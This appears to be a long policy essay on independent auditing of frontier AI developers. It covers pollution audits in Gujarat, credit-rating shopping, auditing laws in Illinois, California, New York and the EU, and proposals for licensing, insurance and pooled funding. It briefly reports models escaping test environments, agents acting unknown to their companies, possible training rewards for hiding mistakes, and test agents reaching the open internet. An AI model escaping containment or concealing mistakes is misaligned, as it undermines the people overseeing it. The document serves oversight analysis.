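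Investors can have their own preferences about a company's rating, for example if they already hold its bonds. A study described in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) found that these preferences are likely to bias the ratings investors pay for. Changing who pays can therefore replace one conflict of interest with another.

A company can also get a flattering result without any agency changing its opinion. *Do Bond Issuers Shop for Favorable Credit Ratings?* reports that new bonds are more likely to be rated by agencies that already take a generous view of the company. Issuers often delay less favourable ratings until after the sale. Both practices were most common for complex bonds, which are harder to rate. An AI developer could similarly choose an evaluator whose honest methods tend to produce reassuring results.

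### When reputation restrains bias

An auditor known for honesty can be worth more to a client because other people will believe the report. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy charged higher prices even in Gujarat's ordinary system. But several of the auditors the board considered most reputable told the researchers that they had cut back or closed their audit business because they could not produce accurate reports at a profit. Competition made the problem worse, since plants could buy a cheaper report from an auditor who measured less.

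Reputation works better in the bond market, where investors lose money if they trust a bad rating. Badoer, Demiroglu and James (2019), in *Ratings Quality and Borrowing Choice*, found that investors demanded higher interest from a company if the rating it had paid for was more favourable than one paid for by investors. The generous rating was then worth less to the company. Investors could adjust in this way because they had a second rating for comparison.

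Scrutiny also reduced the bias in investor-paid ratings, according to the study on CLS Blue Sky Blog. But even a few well-known agencies may not protect their reputations carefully enough. Duflo and colleagues cite recent American history, including the 2008 financial crisis, as evidence that such markets still need a regulator.

AI evaluators such as METR depend heavily on their reputations, and few organisations could replace them. This gives them a stronger reason to be accurate than a Gujarat auditor had. But readers of an AI safety report rarely have a second report on the same question, so they can't discount a generous report the way bond investors discount a generous rating.

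### How much of this applies to AI

The same audit firms reported differently when their incentives changed, and this is the finding that transfers best to AI evaluation. Gujarat's rules on qualifications and penalties had not prevented widespread false reporting. An AI evaluator's expertise and good intentions are therefore not enough to show that its dependence on a developer is harmless.

The size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to AI evaluation. Many auditors in Gujarat sold reports for less than the cost of an honest audit, while METR takes no fee and publishes its methods and the limits of its access. Pressure on an AI evaluator is more likely to affect which questions it agrees to investigate or how it words its conclusions than to make it invent data. Nobody has compared the same AI evaluators under two payment systems, so the size of any bias is unknown.

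#### Measuring the truth

Back-checks worked in Gujarat because pollution has a unit, a standard way of measuring it and a legal limit. AI developers and evaluators still disagree about what to measure and how much risk is acceptable. A result can also depend on how much time and skill the tester puts into getting the model to misbehave. If one evaluator finds a dangerous ability and another doesn't, the second may have been lenient, less skilled or short of time.

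An AI model is easier to back-check than a chimney in one respect, because a saved checkpoint stays the same. A second team could repeat a test on exactly the same model months later if the developer allowed it. Back-checks also suit factual claims, such as how often a monitor was switched off or whether a set of transcripts is complete, which the METR and Redwood researchers checked at OpenAI.

Pay for accuracy would be harder to copy for AI evaluators. An auditor's pollution reading can be checked against a second reading after about ten days, and a credit rating can be checked against the borrower's record after some years. But an evaluator's estimate of the chance of a catastrophe may never have a clear outcome to be checked against. If a fund instead paid evaluators for agreeing with each other, it would reward them for using the same methods and having the same blind spots.

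#### Choosing evaluators at random

In 2009, 42 audit firms worked for the plants in the experiment, and they used standard equipment and procedures. A few dozen organisations worldwide evaluate AI, and they specialise in different risks. If only two of them can do a demanding test in biology, choosing between them at random does little to change their incentives. There are only a handful of leading developers, so an evaluator that loses one as a client loses much more than an auditor who loses one textile mill.

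Secrecy also complicates random assignment, because a developer has good reason to vet any auditor who will see its source code or unreleased models. But if it can reject auditors for any reason, it regains much of the choice that random assignment was meant to remove.

An evaluator also needs time to understand a company's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments could last longer than a year where learning about a client is expensive, as in financial auditing. However, teams in the factory study reported fewer violations at factories they had already visited, which is a reason to limit how long assignments last.

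#### Acting on the results

Gujarat's auditors worked under a court order and reported to a regulator that could close a factory. Even so, about 30% of the plants in the experiment submitted no audit in a typical year, often without punishment. Among plants in the ordinary audit system, the dirtiest seem to have been especially likely to skip the audit. Most AI evaluations are voluntary, so a developer that expects a bad result can decline one more easily than a Gujarat plant could.

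A truthful report may also change little if it has no consequences, as with reports of milder violations in Gujarat. An AI developer that receives an honest but damaging evaluation can usually still release the model, unless a law, a customer or its own safety framework stops it.

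## Laws that require outside inspection

Unlike the factories in Gujarat, AI developers have mostly been free to refuse outside inspection, but this is starting to change. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand access to a model, and Illinois will require annual audits of the largest developers from 2028. California and New York have also passed AI safety laws, but these still let developers decide whether to invite an inspector.

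### Illinois's annual audits

Illinois, California and New York all have safety laws for frontier developers, but only Illinois requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires audits of the same large developers that must publish a framework under California's SB 53. Each developer must hire an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later.

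The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act's main section, which requires it to publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report with each new model, and avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. In a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, an auditor could look at the company's test results and state publicly whether it had followed its rules. But the auditor could not require stricter rules, because the developer writes the framework.

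The auditor has a right to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including the full text of documents the developer redacted before publishing. But the developer may require the auditor to read the material on its premises, and may restrict note-taking and copying. These limits make theft harder, but they could make a large investigation impractical. The researchers who studied the Hugging Face attack could not have read the transcripts in time without software to analyse them, and a developer could argue that such software makes copies.

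Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, with an explanation of the redactions where possible. It sends the same redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. If officials ask for access to the report, the developer may again redact it. Another clause exempts any unredacted audit report in the state's possession from freedom of information requests. The drafters therefore seem to have expected officials to obtain some unredacted reports, but the Act doesn't specify how.

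#### The auditor's independence

The developer chooses the auditor and pays for the audit. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. These rules remove the crudest incentives to write a favorable report, but a developer that dislikes a report can still hire a different auditor the next year. The Act does not define "financial interest". Owning shares in the developer would clearly count, but it is less clear whether Accenture's sales work for Anthropic would.

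The Act protects employees who work on serious safety incidents and report a substantial danger or a violation to state or federal officials, or to certain people inside the company. The auditor is not on that list. An employee who is afraid to speak to the auditor could go to the attorney general instead, but the auditor might never learn what the employee reported.

The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Violations include having no audit, misleading the public and failing to follow the framework. A bad audit does not automatically lead to a penalty or stop a release, but the attorney general can use it as evidence in a case.

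### California's rules for auditors

California's governor signed two bills on auditing on 9 September 2026. Both regulate auditors, and neither requires a developer to hire one.

SB 813 creates a state designation for "independent verification organisations", private bodies with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency must publish the criteria by 1 January 2028. The agency must consider whether an applicant has enough technical expertise, manages its conflicts of interest and can reach conclusions free of the assessed company's control. The assessed company may pay the organisation at market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. Critics object to letting developers choose and pay their own verifiers.

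The law explicitly does not require audits. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework". A developer's main legal incentive to take part is that an audit that followed the state's standards is relevant, though not conclusive, evidence if someone sues over harm caused by its model. A careful company could use the audit in its defence, and a company without one might have to explain why.

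AB 1405 is stricter with auditors. Its author is Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the Assembly member to whom evaluators had confided their worry about being let back in. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct an audit of compliance with California law on AI systems without joining a public register, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Registered auditors may not:

- audit a company if they have an interest or relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence;
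- evaluate a system or process that they helped to design or operate;
- assign someone who held a relevant job at the company in the past 12 months.

The rule against auditing one's own work would prevent a firm like Goodfire, which helps OpenAI correct its models' behaviour, from conducting a covered audit of a safeguard it had helped to build. Earlier versions of the bill would also have stopped auditors from taking a job at the company they audited for 12 months after the audit. The final law is weaker and only stops individuals from seeking or accepting such a job while they are working on the audit.

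The auditor's report must describe any material gaps in the evidence or access, so a registered auditor cannot honestly omit that the company withheld important records. The auditor must give the report to the company, but the law doesn't require either of them to publish it or send it to the state. If an auditor breaks the rules, the state can remove it from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's standards instead of some of these rules.

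### New York's reports to a regulator

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amended version in March 2026, after asking for changes that brought it closer to SB 53. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* requires large developers to publish a framework, follow it and explain how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. They must also disclose how much outside evaluators were involved with each new model, though a developer that used none could comply by saying so.

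The Act does more to inform the government than outside evaluators. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Every three months, or on another agreed schedule, large developers must also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. Large developers share the office's operating costs but cannot choose its staff.

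Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the department has regulated cybersecurity for almost a decade and can write rules to implement the Act "as needed". The department might use this power to demand more detailed reports, but it is less clear whether it could require an outside audit, which the legislature did not include in the Act. The penalties for breaking a framework or misleading the public are the same as in Illinois.

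### The European Union's inspection powers

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes a model has such risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Under Article 55, the provider must evaluate the model, try to make it misbehave, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

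Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties through its AI Office. It can use three powers, each stronger than the last:

1. Under Article 91, it can demand documents and any other information it needs to assess compliance.
2. Under Article 92, it can evaluate the model itself if that information is not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts to do the work and demand access through an API or by other technical means, including access to source code.
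3. Under Article 93, it can tell the provider to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater. The Commission can impose it for breaking the rules themselves, and also for ignoring a request for information or refusing access to a model.

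#### The Code of Practice and its exceptions

Article 55 does not require developers to use outside evaluators. The commitment to use them appears in the safety chapter of a voluntary Code of Practice, which the EU published in July 2025. Developers that sign the chapter can use it to show that they comply with the Act, while others must show compliance another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, but Meta declined in 2025.

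Signatories agree to use independent outside evaluators in addition to their own tests. The evaluators need expertise in the risk they are studying, experience testing models, adequate information security and a commitment to protect confidential business information. The Code has two exceptions. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed. It can also skip it if it looked for qualified evaluators early enough, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found none.

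Both exceptions have practical reasons: assessing every minor update from scratch would waste scarce expertise, and only a few organisations can do the most demanding tests. But the developer makes the initial judgement in both cases, by comparing the new model with the old one or deciding whether an applicant is qualified. The AI Office can challenge that judgement, because the developer has to justify it in a report to the office.

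Signatories also agree to give some outside evaluators free access after release. This access includes the most capable version of the model, its chain of thought and, if one exists, a version with few safeguards. The developer publishes the criteria for selecting these evaluators and applies them itself.

#### What the Commission has used so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. In one set, the office asked about security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. It sent another set to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data.

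On 6 November, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about models that had escaped their test environments. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the companies had reported incidents but the Commission did not have a full picture, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. Virkkunen said it had learned of some cases from the press, and that companies were sometimes unaware of what their own agents were doing.

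Virkkunen also told reporters that the Act obliges developers of very capable models to use outside experts. That claim goes further than the wording of Article 55, so a developer that has not signed the Code might contest it. The AI Office is consulting specialists on how embedded evaluations should work, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants*.

By early December, the Commission had not publicly announced any evaluation under Article 92 or any fine under these rules. Four months is a short time for a new regulator, and Virkkunen said that requests for information always come first and that investigations could follow. The Commission has shown that it will request information, but it has not yet tested whether a developer would give its inspectors access.

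### The laws side by side

The EU column covers both the Act and the Code.

| Question | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must be inspected? | Large frontier developers | Nobody | Nobody, but large developers must report to the state | Providers of general-purpose models, if the Commission decides to; signatories also agree to outside evaluation of the riskiest models |
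| Who chooses the inspector? | The developer | The developer, if it wants an audit | No inspector; state officials review reports | The Commission for its own evaluations; the developer under the Code |
| Who pays? | The developer, whatever the result | Usually the developer, whatever the result | Large developers fund the state office | The Commission for its own evaluations; the Code leaves fees open |
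| What access is guaranteed? | All materials reasonably necessary for the audit | None, but a registered auditor must report gaps | None for outsiders | Documents, the model and source code for the Commission; adequate access for evaluators under the Code |
| Who sees the report? | The developer; the state and the public get a redacted version | The developer | The public sees the developer's own redacted reports; the state also gets confidential summaries | The AI Office; the public gets a summary of the developer's report if necessary |
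| What happens after a bad result? | Up to $1 million, then $3 million, if the developer broke the law or its framework | No direct penalty, but courts can consider the audit | The same maximum penalties as in Illinois | Orders to fix, restrict or withdraw the model; fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| When does it take effect? | Audits from January 2028 | Criteria due by January 2028; register from January 2029 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026; models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 |

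Illinois is the only one of the four to guarantee a yearly outside inspection. The EU has greater powers and much larger fines, but the Commission decides when to use them, and the outside evaluations under the Code are voluntary and have exceptions.

### The White House Accord and Congress

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and that Trump would name someone to oversee it. The accord broadly resembles the Illinois law and didn't have to wait until 2028. But it is voluntary, so a company can dismiss its auditor or refuse to share records without breaking the law.

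No federal law requires outside inspection of frontier models, and no bill requiring it appears to have passed either house of Congress by early December. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would go further than any of the state laws. It would require developers to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy and to hand over code, training data and model weights on request.

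The federal government could also weaken the state laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's article on New York explains that an executive order from Trump directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard". The Illinois law lets developers follow a federal standard instead, but only if the state has found it substantially equivalent and it includes independent audits. These conditions would not protect the Illinois audits if Congress or a court overrode the state law altogether.

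### Access without the company's invitation

#### Platform data under Article 40

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets researchers study very large online platforms without the platforms' invitation. It applies to platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including X, Facebook and TikTok. A researcher applies to a national regulator for access to a platform's data. The regulator sends the platform a request to provide the data if it is satisfied that the researcher is independent of commercial interests, can protect the data and will study a systemic risk in the EU.

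The platform can ask for changes if it doesn't have the data or if sharing it would seriously endanger security or trade secrets. It must then suggest another way to meet the researcher's need, and the regulator decides. The researcher must publish the results free of charge. This procedure partly answers Michael Wagner's complaint about "independence by permission", because the regulator, not the platform, decides who gets access. But it does not stop the platform from changing its service during a study.

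Another part of Article 40 requires platforms to let qualified researchers, including some at non-profits, use data that is already public. The main enforcement so far concerns this simpler requirement. In October 2025, the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made access too burdensome. That December, it fined X €120 million, partly for breaching the same requirement. The procedure for non-public data opened only in late October 2025, so it has a much shorter record.

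Article 40 is of limited use to AI evaluators because it covers platforms, not the models themselves. Researchers could use it to study how Grok's images spread on X, where Grok posts, but not to examine a model that a developer offers only through an API, unless the Commission had designated that service as a platform or search engine.

#### A safe harbour for good-faith testers

Safety testers may need to get around safeguards, but most developers' terms ban attempts to do so, and testers who use ordinary accounts therefore risk a suspension or a lawsuit. In March 2024, Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues proposed protections against both risks in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*.

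Under the legal part of the proposal, a developer would promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its rules for reporting vulnerabilities. Under the technical part, it would also promise not to suspend their accounts for such research. The developer might not be able to tell a researcher from an attacker, so an independent body such as a university could vet researchers in advance, or the developer could offer a fair appeal after a suspension. More than 350 researchers, journalists and others signed an open letter supporting the idea.

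Developers can fairly object that an attacker could claim to be a researcher. The proposal partly addresses this by requiring testers to report flaws responsibly and avoid causing harm. It would not excuse someone who used a dangerous answer to commit a crime. Because appeals come after a suspension, the company can also stop suspicious activity first and correct a mistake later.

None of the American laws described here includes such a safe harbour. The EU's Code of Practice has a narrower one. Signatories agree not to retaliate, legally or technically, against outside evaluators they give access to after release, if the evaluators meet conditions such as not deliberately disrupting the service or endangering public safety. The developer can normally delay publication of the evaluators' findings by at most 30 business days. These protections cover only evaluators the developer has selected,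 so they exclude anonymous testers.

### When a developer refuses to hand over training records

Suppose an evaluator wants to find out whether a developer rewarded its model for hiding mistakes, but the developer refuses its request for the reward records from reinforcement learning. Without a contract entitling it to the records, the evaluator can at most publish the fact that it asked, and it may not be free to do that.

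From 2028, the official auditor in Illinois will have a right to the records only if they are reasonably necessary to check compliance, and ordinary evaluators will gain no right to them. The auditor will have a good case for access if the developer has promised in its framework to look for rewards that encourage deception. If the framework doesn't mention training, the developer can argue that the records are irrelevant.

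If the developer still refuses, the auditor can report the refusal, but only the attorney general can sue. The Act lists no penalty for withholding records from an auditor, so the attorney general would probably have to argue that an audit done without the necessary records does not meet the law's requirements.

If a developer refused an outside evaluator's request, California's new laws would not require it to hand anything over. From 2029, a registered auditor conducting a covered audit would have to state in its report what was missing, but the developer could keep the report private. In New York, the evaluator could report the refusal to the state office. The office does not represent the evaluator, but the attorney general could sue if the developer had broken its own framework or misled the public.

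In the EU, the evaluator could alert the AI Office, which could demand the records under Article 91 if it needed them to assess compliance. Under the Code, developers should also give a model's evaluators relevant information about its training data where appropriate, so a signatory might have to explain its refusal. The office could then evaluate the model itself and appoint the evaluator as one of its experts. Without that appointment, the evaluator might never see the records.

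The White House Accord would give the evaluator no legal remedy. Article 40 probably would not help either, since it was written for research on platforms' effects. A safe harbour would protect only tests of the finished model.

The size of the penalty also matters. Suppose the developer has annual revenue of $20 billion and the records would reveal a fault that costs it $100 million. In Illinois, the maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million, so refusing to hand them over would cost far less than disclosure even if the penalty were certain. In the EU, the maximum fine would be 3% of revenue, or $600 million, so refusing would cost more on average if the chance of receiving the full fine were above one in six. These figures leave out damage to the company's reputation, which could be larger than the Illinois penalty.

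### Objections to mandatory inspection

#### Cost

Inspection costs both the state and the developer money. A state agency estimated that an earlier version of AB 1405 would cost it $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). The final law allows registration fees to cover reasonable costs, but high fees could keep small non-profits from registering.

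The burden on the developers that Illinois covers is easier to justify. A hypothetical $5 million audit would equal 1% of revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold and 0.025% for one with $20 billion. Smaller companies are exempt. Qualified auditors may be scarcer than money, since every large developer will need one at about the same time.

#### Leaks

To reduce the risk of leaks, Illinois allows on-site reading and confidentiality rules and exempts audit records from public records requests, while the EU's Code requires evaluators to have adequate security. These measures are reasonable, but they shift some of the risk to the public, because the more a developer can redact, the harder it is for anyone else to judge the auditor's conclusion.

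#### Box-ticking

A mandatory audit can become a formality, as it did in Gujarat. Illinois auditors will have a further problem. They check a developer against rules that the developer itself wrote, so a company with a vague framework could pass easily while one with a demanding framework fails.

The Act partly addresses this by requiring a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, which could expose a safety team that has no authority. The auditor must also explain its methods and any material deviation from the law's requirements. Over several years, readers could compare how auditors treat different companies.

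#### Rules that age quickly

Legislators work slowly compared with AI developers. The first Illinois audits will take place in 2028 and cover models that may not exist yet. The threshold of 10²⁶ operations may also become outdated. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed it today, but analysts expect about 30 to do so by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Better training methods could also make a smaller model dangerous while keeping it below the threshold.

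The revenue limit means that 200 models would not require 200 company audits, since one large developer may train many of them. Legislators have also provided some ways to update the rules. New York's regulator can write new ones, and from 2029 the Illinois agency must publish a yearly report with any changes it recommends to Illinois's Act. The EU can revise its Code more easily than its AI Act. However, rules that officials can update quickly are also easier to weaken under pressure from developers or other governments.

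## Proposals to change who chooses and pays the inspector

Even under the Illinois law, developers will choose and pay their own auditors. Several proposals would give those roles to someone else, such as an insurer, an industry fund or a government. Another popular proposal would let developers keep choosing and paying the inspector but require the inspector to hold a licence.

### Licensed verification organisations

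*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) sets out an early version of the licensing idea. The government would decide what level of safety it wants and license private bodies to check for it. Developers would pay these bodies, which would compete for their business.

Six years later, Hadfield and Clark (2026) returned to the subject in *Regulatory Markets*, arguing that present AI rules have a "technical deficit". Canada's toy rules specify how fast a flame may spread across a doll's fabric, while AI rules require developers to manage risks without specifying how to measure them or how much risk is acceptable. Industry standards have not filled the gap, because they mostly describe management procedures. Supporters of licensing think that competing private experts could write better technical rules than a legislature and update them faster.

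Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a voluntary system in which companies undergo verification to earn a trusted signal and more legal certainty. Connecticut has authorised a pilot with up to five verifiers, and a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026 would require the largest developers to hire a verifier.

#### Shopping for a lenient verifier

The main objection is that developers would look for the verifier most likely to pass them. In *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026) compares this to bond issuers shopping for credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. He argues that competition among verifiers, which is supposed to improve them, would reward the lenient ones.

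This can happen even if every verifier is honest. Suppose five verifiers use different methods, and each has an independent 20% chance of passing a model that should fail. A developer assigned one at random has a 20% chance of getting a pass. If the developer can learn all five verifiers' likely verdicts before choosing, the chance that at least one would pass the model is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%.

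Supporters reply that the state can withdraw a lenient verifier's licence. Weil answers that officials would need enough expertise to challenge the verifiers' technical judgements, and that a government with such expertise would have less reason to use private verifiers. He is right that licensing still requires public expertise, but he may overstate how much. Officials could order back-checks like those in Gujarat, which require far fewer experts than inspecting every developer. Withdrawing a licence would still be difficult if only two verifiers could do a particular kind of test.

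#### When missing evidence counts as a finding

In November 2026, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues published a more detailed design in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*. Before testing, the verifier would record its question, its methods and the evidence it needs. A company that objected to a request would have to suggest an alternative, and a neutral arbitrator would make a binding decision. METR's and Apollo's public agreements with developers do not mention such an arbitrator.

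The verifier's report would separate what passed, what failed and what the verifier could not assess. "Insufficient evidence" would be a valid result, so a company could not pass by withholding information. Suppose a developer claims to monitor all its AI agents but hands over only half the logs. The verifier could truthfully write that it "found no failures" in those logs, but many readers would take this as a pass. The proposed rule would require the verifier to report that it could not assess the claim.

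Kalkar and colleagues describe a case in Michigan, where the state's auditor asked the unemployment agency for data on its automated system. The agency depended on an outside software developer for the data and failed to provide credible, complete and timely records, which hampered later audits.

Brundage and colleagues go further, proposing that auditors assume the worst if a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditing standards allow in some cases. Both rules work only if someone, such as a regulator or a large customer, requires the developer to pass the audit. Otherwise, the developer can accept a finding of insufficient evidence and release its model anyway.

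#### Who could capture the licensing system

Under the November design, a separate body would license the verifiers and review their work, including some randomly chosen assessments. Verifiers could not sell advice or repairs to the companies they assess. But the reviewers would probably come from the same small pool as the verifiers, and many people in that pool share friends and professional networks with AI company staff. They may overlook the same risks as those staff even if no one pressures them.

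Developers could also influence the system by narrowing the range of harms that inspectors check for. According to Kalkar and colleagues, Anthropic offered Congress a draft bill under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Even a strictly independent verifier applying that threshold could ignore most of the harm that AI does in ordinary use. But a narrow remit lets a new institution concentrate its few experts on the worst dangers.

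### Compulsory liability insurance

Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, would give the verifier's job to an insurer. Every frontier developer would have to buy liability insurance, which pays for harm that the developer causes to others. Insurers would have a financial reason to estimate the risk accurately, because they would lose money on claims if they charged too little and lose customers to competitors if they charged too much. The government would set the minimum coverage and check that insurers can pay claims, but would not have to judge any AI model.

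The product-testing company UL began this way in 1894. Fire insurers backed it because they paid when buildings burned down, so they needed honest tests of electrical equipment. Manufacturers now pay for UL's tests. Weil thinks this works because a product's buyers are usually the people it could hurt. An AI agent can harm a company that has never dealt with its developer, so the developer's customers have less reason to demand a strict test.

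Insurers may also invest in safety where their customers would not. The Institute for Law and AI uses the example of a fireproof house, which protects the neighbours too. The owner has little reason to pay for the neighbours' safety, but an insurer that covers the whole street has a reason to.

#### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. A developer must insure itself against claims of up to $500 million. The insurer estimates a 2% chance each year of a single claim for the full amount, so its expected loss is $10 million a year. It adds 30% for costs and profit and charges $13 million a year.

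An auditor then finds that the developer's test agents can reach the open internet, and the developer closes the gap. The insurer lowers its estimate to 1.2%, so the expected loss falls to $6 million and the premium to $7.8 million. The developer saves $5.2 million a year, which more than covers a $1 million audit.

The insurer also has a reason to choose a strict auditor. If a lenient auditor wrongly reported that the developer had closed the gap, the insurer would collect $7.8 million against expected claims of $10 million. It would lose $2.2 million a year on average, before its own costs.

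#### No loss history

The example assumes that the insurer can tell a 2% risk from a 1.2% risk. Insurers have centuries of records on fires but almost none on frontier AI. If reasonable estimates ranged from 0.5% to 5%, the premium could be anywhere from $3.25 million to $32.5 million, and the audit's effect on it would be small compared with that range. The developer would probably buy from the cheapest insurer, which might just be the one with the most optimistic estimate.

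Weil replies that insurers covered satellites before there was any record of losses, and nuclear reactors before any had melted down. Insurers can charge a high price when they are unsure of the risk, which would give developers a reason to make their systems easier to inspect. This is a good answer to the claim that nobody would sell such insurance, but it doesn't show that insurers would inspect developers well. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, the cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify customers' security. Insurers can also protect themselves by raising prices or excluding some harms instead of inspecting developers.

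#### Losses too large to insure

An insurer cannot lose more than it has. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a disaster costing $1 trillion has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year. Society's expected loss is $1 billion a year. But an insurer with $5 billion would go bankrupt after paying out that $5 billion, so its own expected loss is only $5 million a year. Even if the policy had no coverage limit, the premium would reflect just 0.5% of society's expected loss.

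Weil accepts that insurance alone cannot deal with such disasters. He suggests that all frontier developers share the cost of a catastrophe that any one of them causes, as American nuclear operators do, or that the government cover losses above a certain amount. The first option would give developers a reason to watch each other. The second would help victims, but it could make developers and insurers less careful because taxpayers would bear the largest losses.

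He also argues that many precautions against ordinary claims, such as better containment during tests, also reduce the risk of catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face supports this, since it began with a containment failure.

#### Harms that no one can sue over

Liability insurance pays only when the developer is legally responsible. Fathom's *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance* points out that insurers cannot price AI risk without rules on who is responsible for which harm. Some harms may never lead to a successful claim. If a chatbot made millions of people slightly more dependent on it, few could prove what they had lost. If a model secretly favoured one politician, voters might have no right to sue. An audit that uncovered either problem would barely change the premium, so the insurer would have little reason to pay for such audits.

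#### Who could capture the insurer

A developer could lobby for a low minimum level of cover. If the law required only $10 million, the insurer would have little at stake and might not inspect thoroughly. A developer could also buy cover from an insurer it owned, unless the law prohibited this. And insurers have no natural reason to publish what they find, so Weil wants them to disclose their risk assessments and be liable for false ones.

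### Pooled funding and neutral assignment

Companies in an industry can also pay for inspections jointly. In 1865, a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery, killing one person and injuring several others. More than 20 business owners then founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. It became the first TÜV, one of a group of organisations that now inspect cars, medical devices and other products. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that AI companies do something similar before a disaster happens.

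Each company would pay, for example, 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. At 2025 levels, this would have been roughly $10 million to $50 million for each leading company. A non-profit would run the fund, choose and pay the assessors, and move them to a different company after a set period.

The German precedent supports shared inspection, but the boiler association also insured its members, so a careless inspection could cost it money. Under this plan, the fund would only pay for assessments, so it would lose nothing if an assessor missed a fault.

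#### Making companies pay

Companies could stop paying into a voluntary fund if they disliked its reports. Meta's Oversight Board, an outside body that reviews the company's decisions on users' posts, has a similar weakness. Meta cannot take back the $130 million it put into a trust for the board, but the board needs further payments from Meta to keep working.

Kalkar and colleagues therefore want a law that makes companies pay. They cite the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of American listed companies and can take legal action to collect its fees. The board's example shows that a compulsory levy can work, but it doesn't support neutral assignment, because listed companies still choose their own auditors. The evidence for neutral assignment comes mainly from the Gujarat experiment.

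Under this plan, verifiers would bid for work by submitting test plans, and an independent committee would choose among the qualified bidders. The developer could object only by documenting a conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications. The verifier would be paid for completing agreed stages of the work, whatever it found. Part of the fund would pay for repeat tests and incident investigations, which neither the companies nor the original verifier could block.

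Evaluators' capacity may be a tighter constraint than money. If five companies each contributed $10 million, the fund could pay for about 50 audits at $1 million each, probably more than the existing evaluators could carry out properly in a year.

#### Who could capture the fund

The fund's administrator would become the verifiers' most important customer. At present, a verifier that upsets one developer may still find work with another, but one that upset the administrator could lose nearly all its work. Companies would therefore have a strong reason to influence the choice of administrator. Kalkar and colleagues would exclude companies and verifiers from running the fund, while Koivula and Tlaie would give industry and civil society a say. Industry advice could make the tests more realistic, but it would also give companies a way to influence the fund.

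A fund also cannot make a developer open its systems. Unless a law or contract guarantees access, a developer could pay its share and still refuse to show the assessor its training records.

### Government institutes as evaluators

Taxpayers can fund the inspector instead. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), whose work Google supported, report in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* that the UK AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. According to Brundage and colleagues, the institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, while METR has between 21 and 50 staff.

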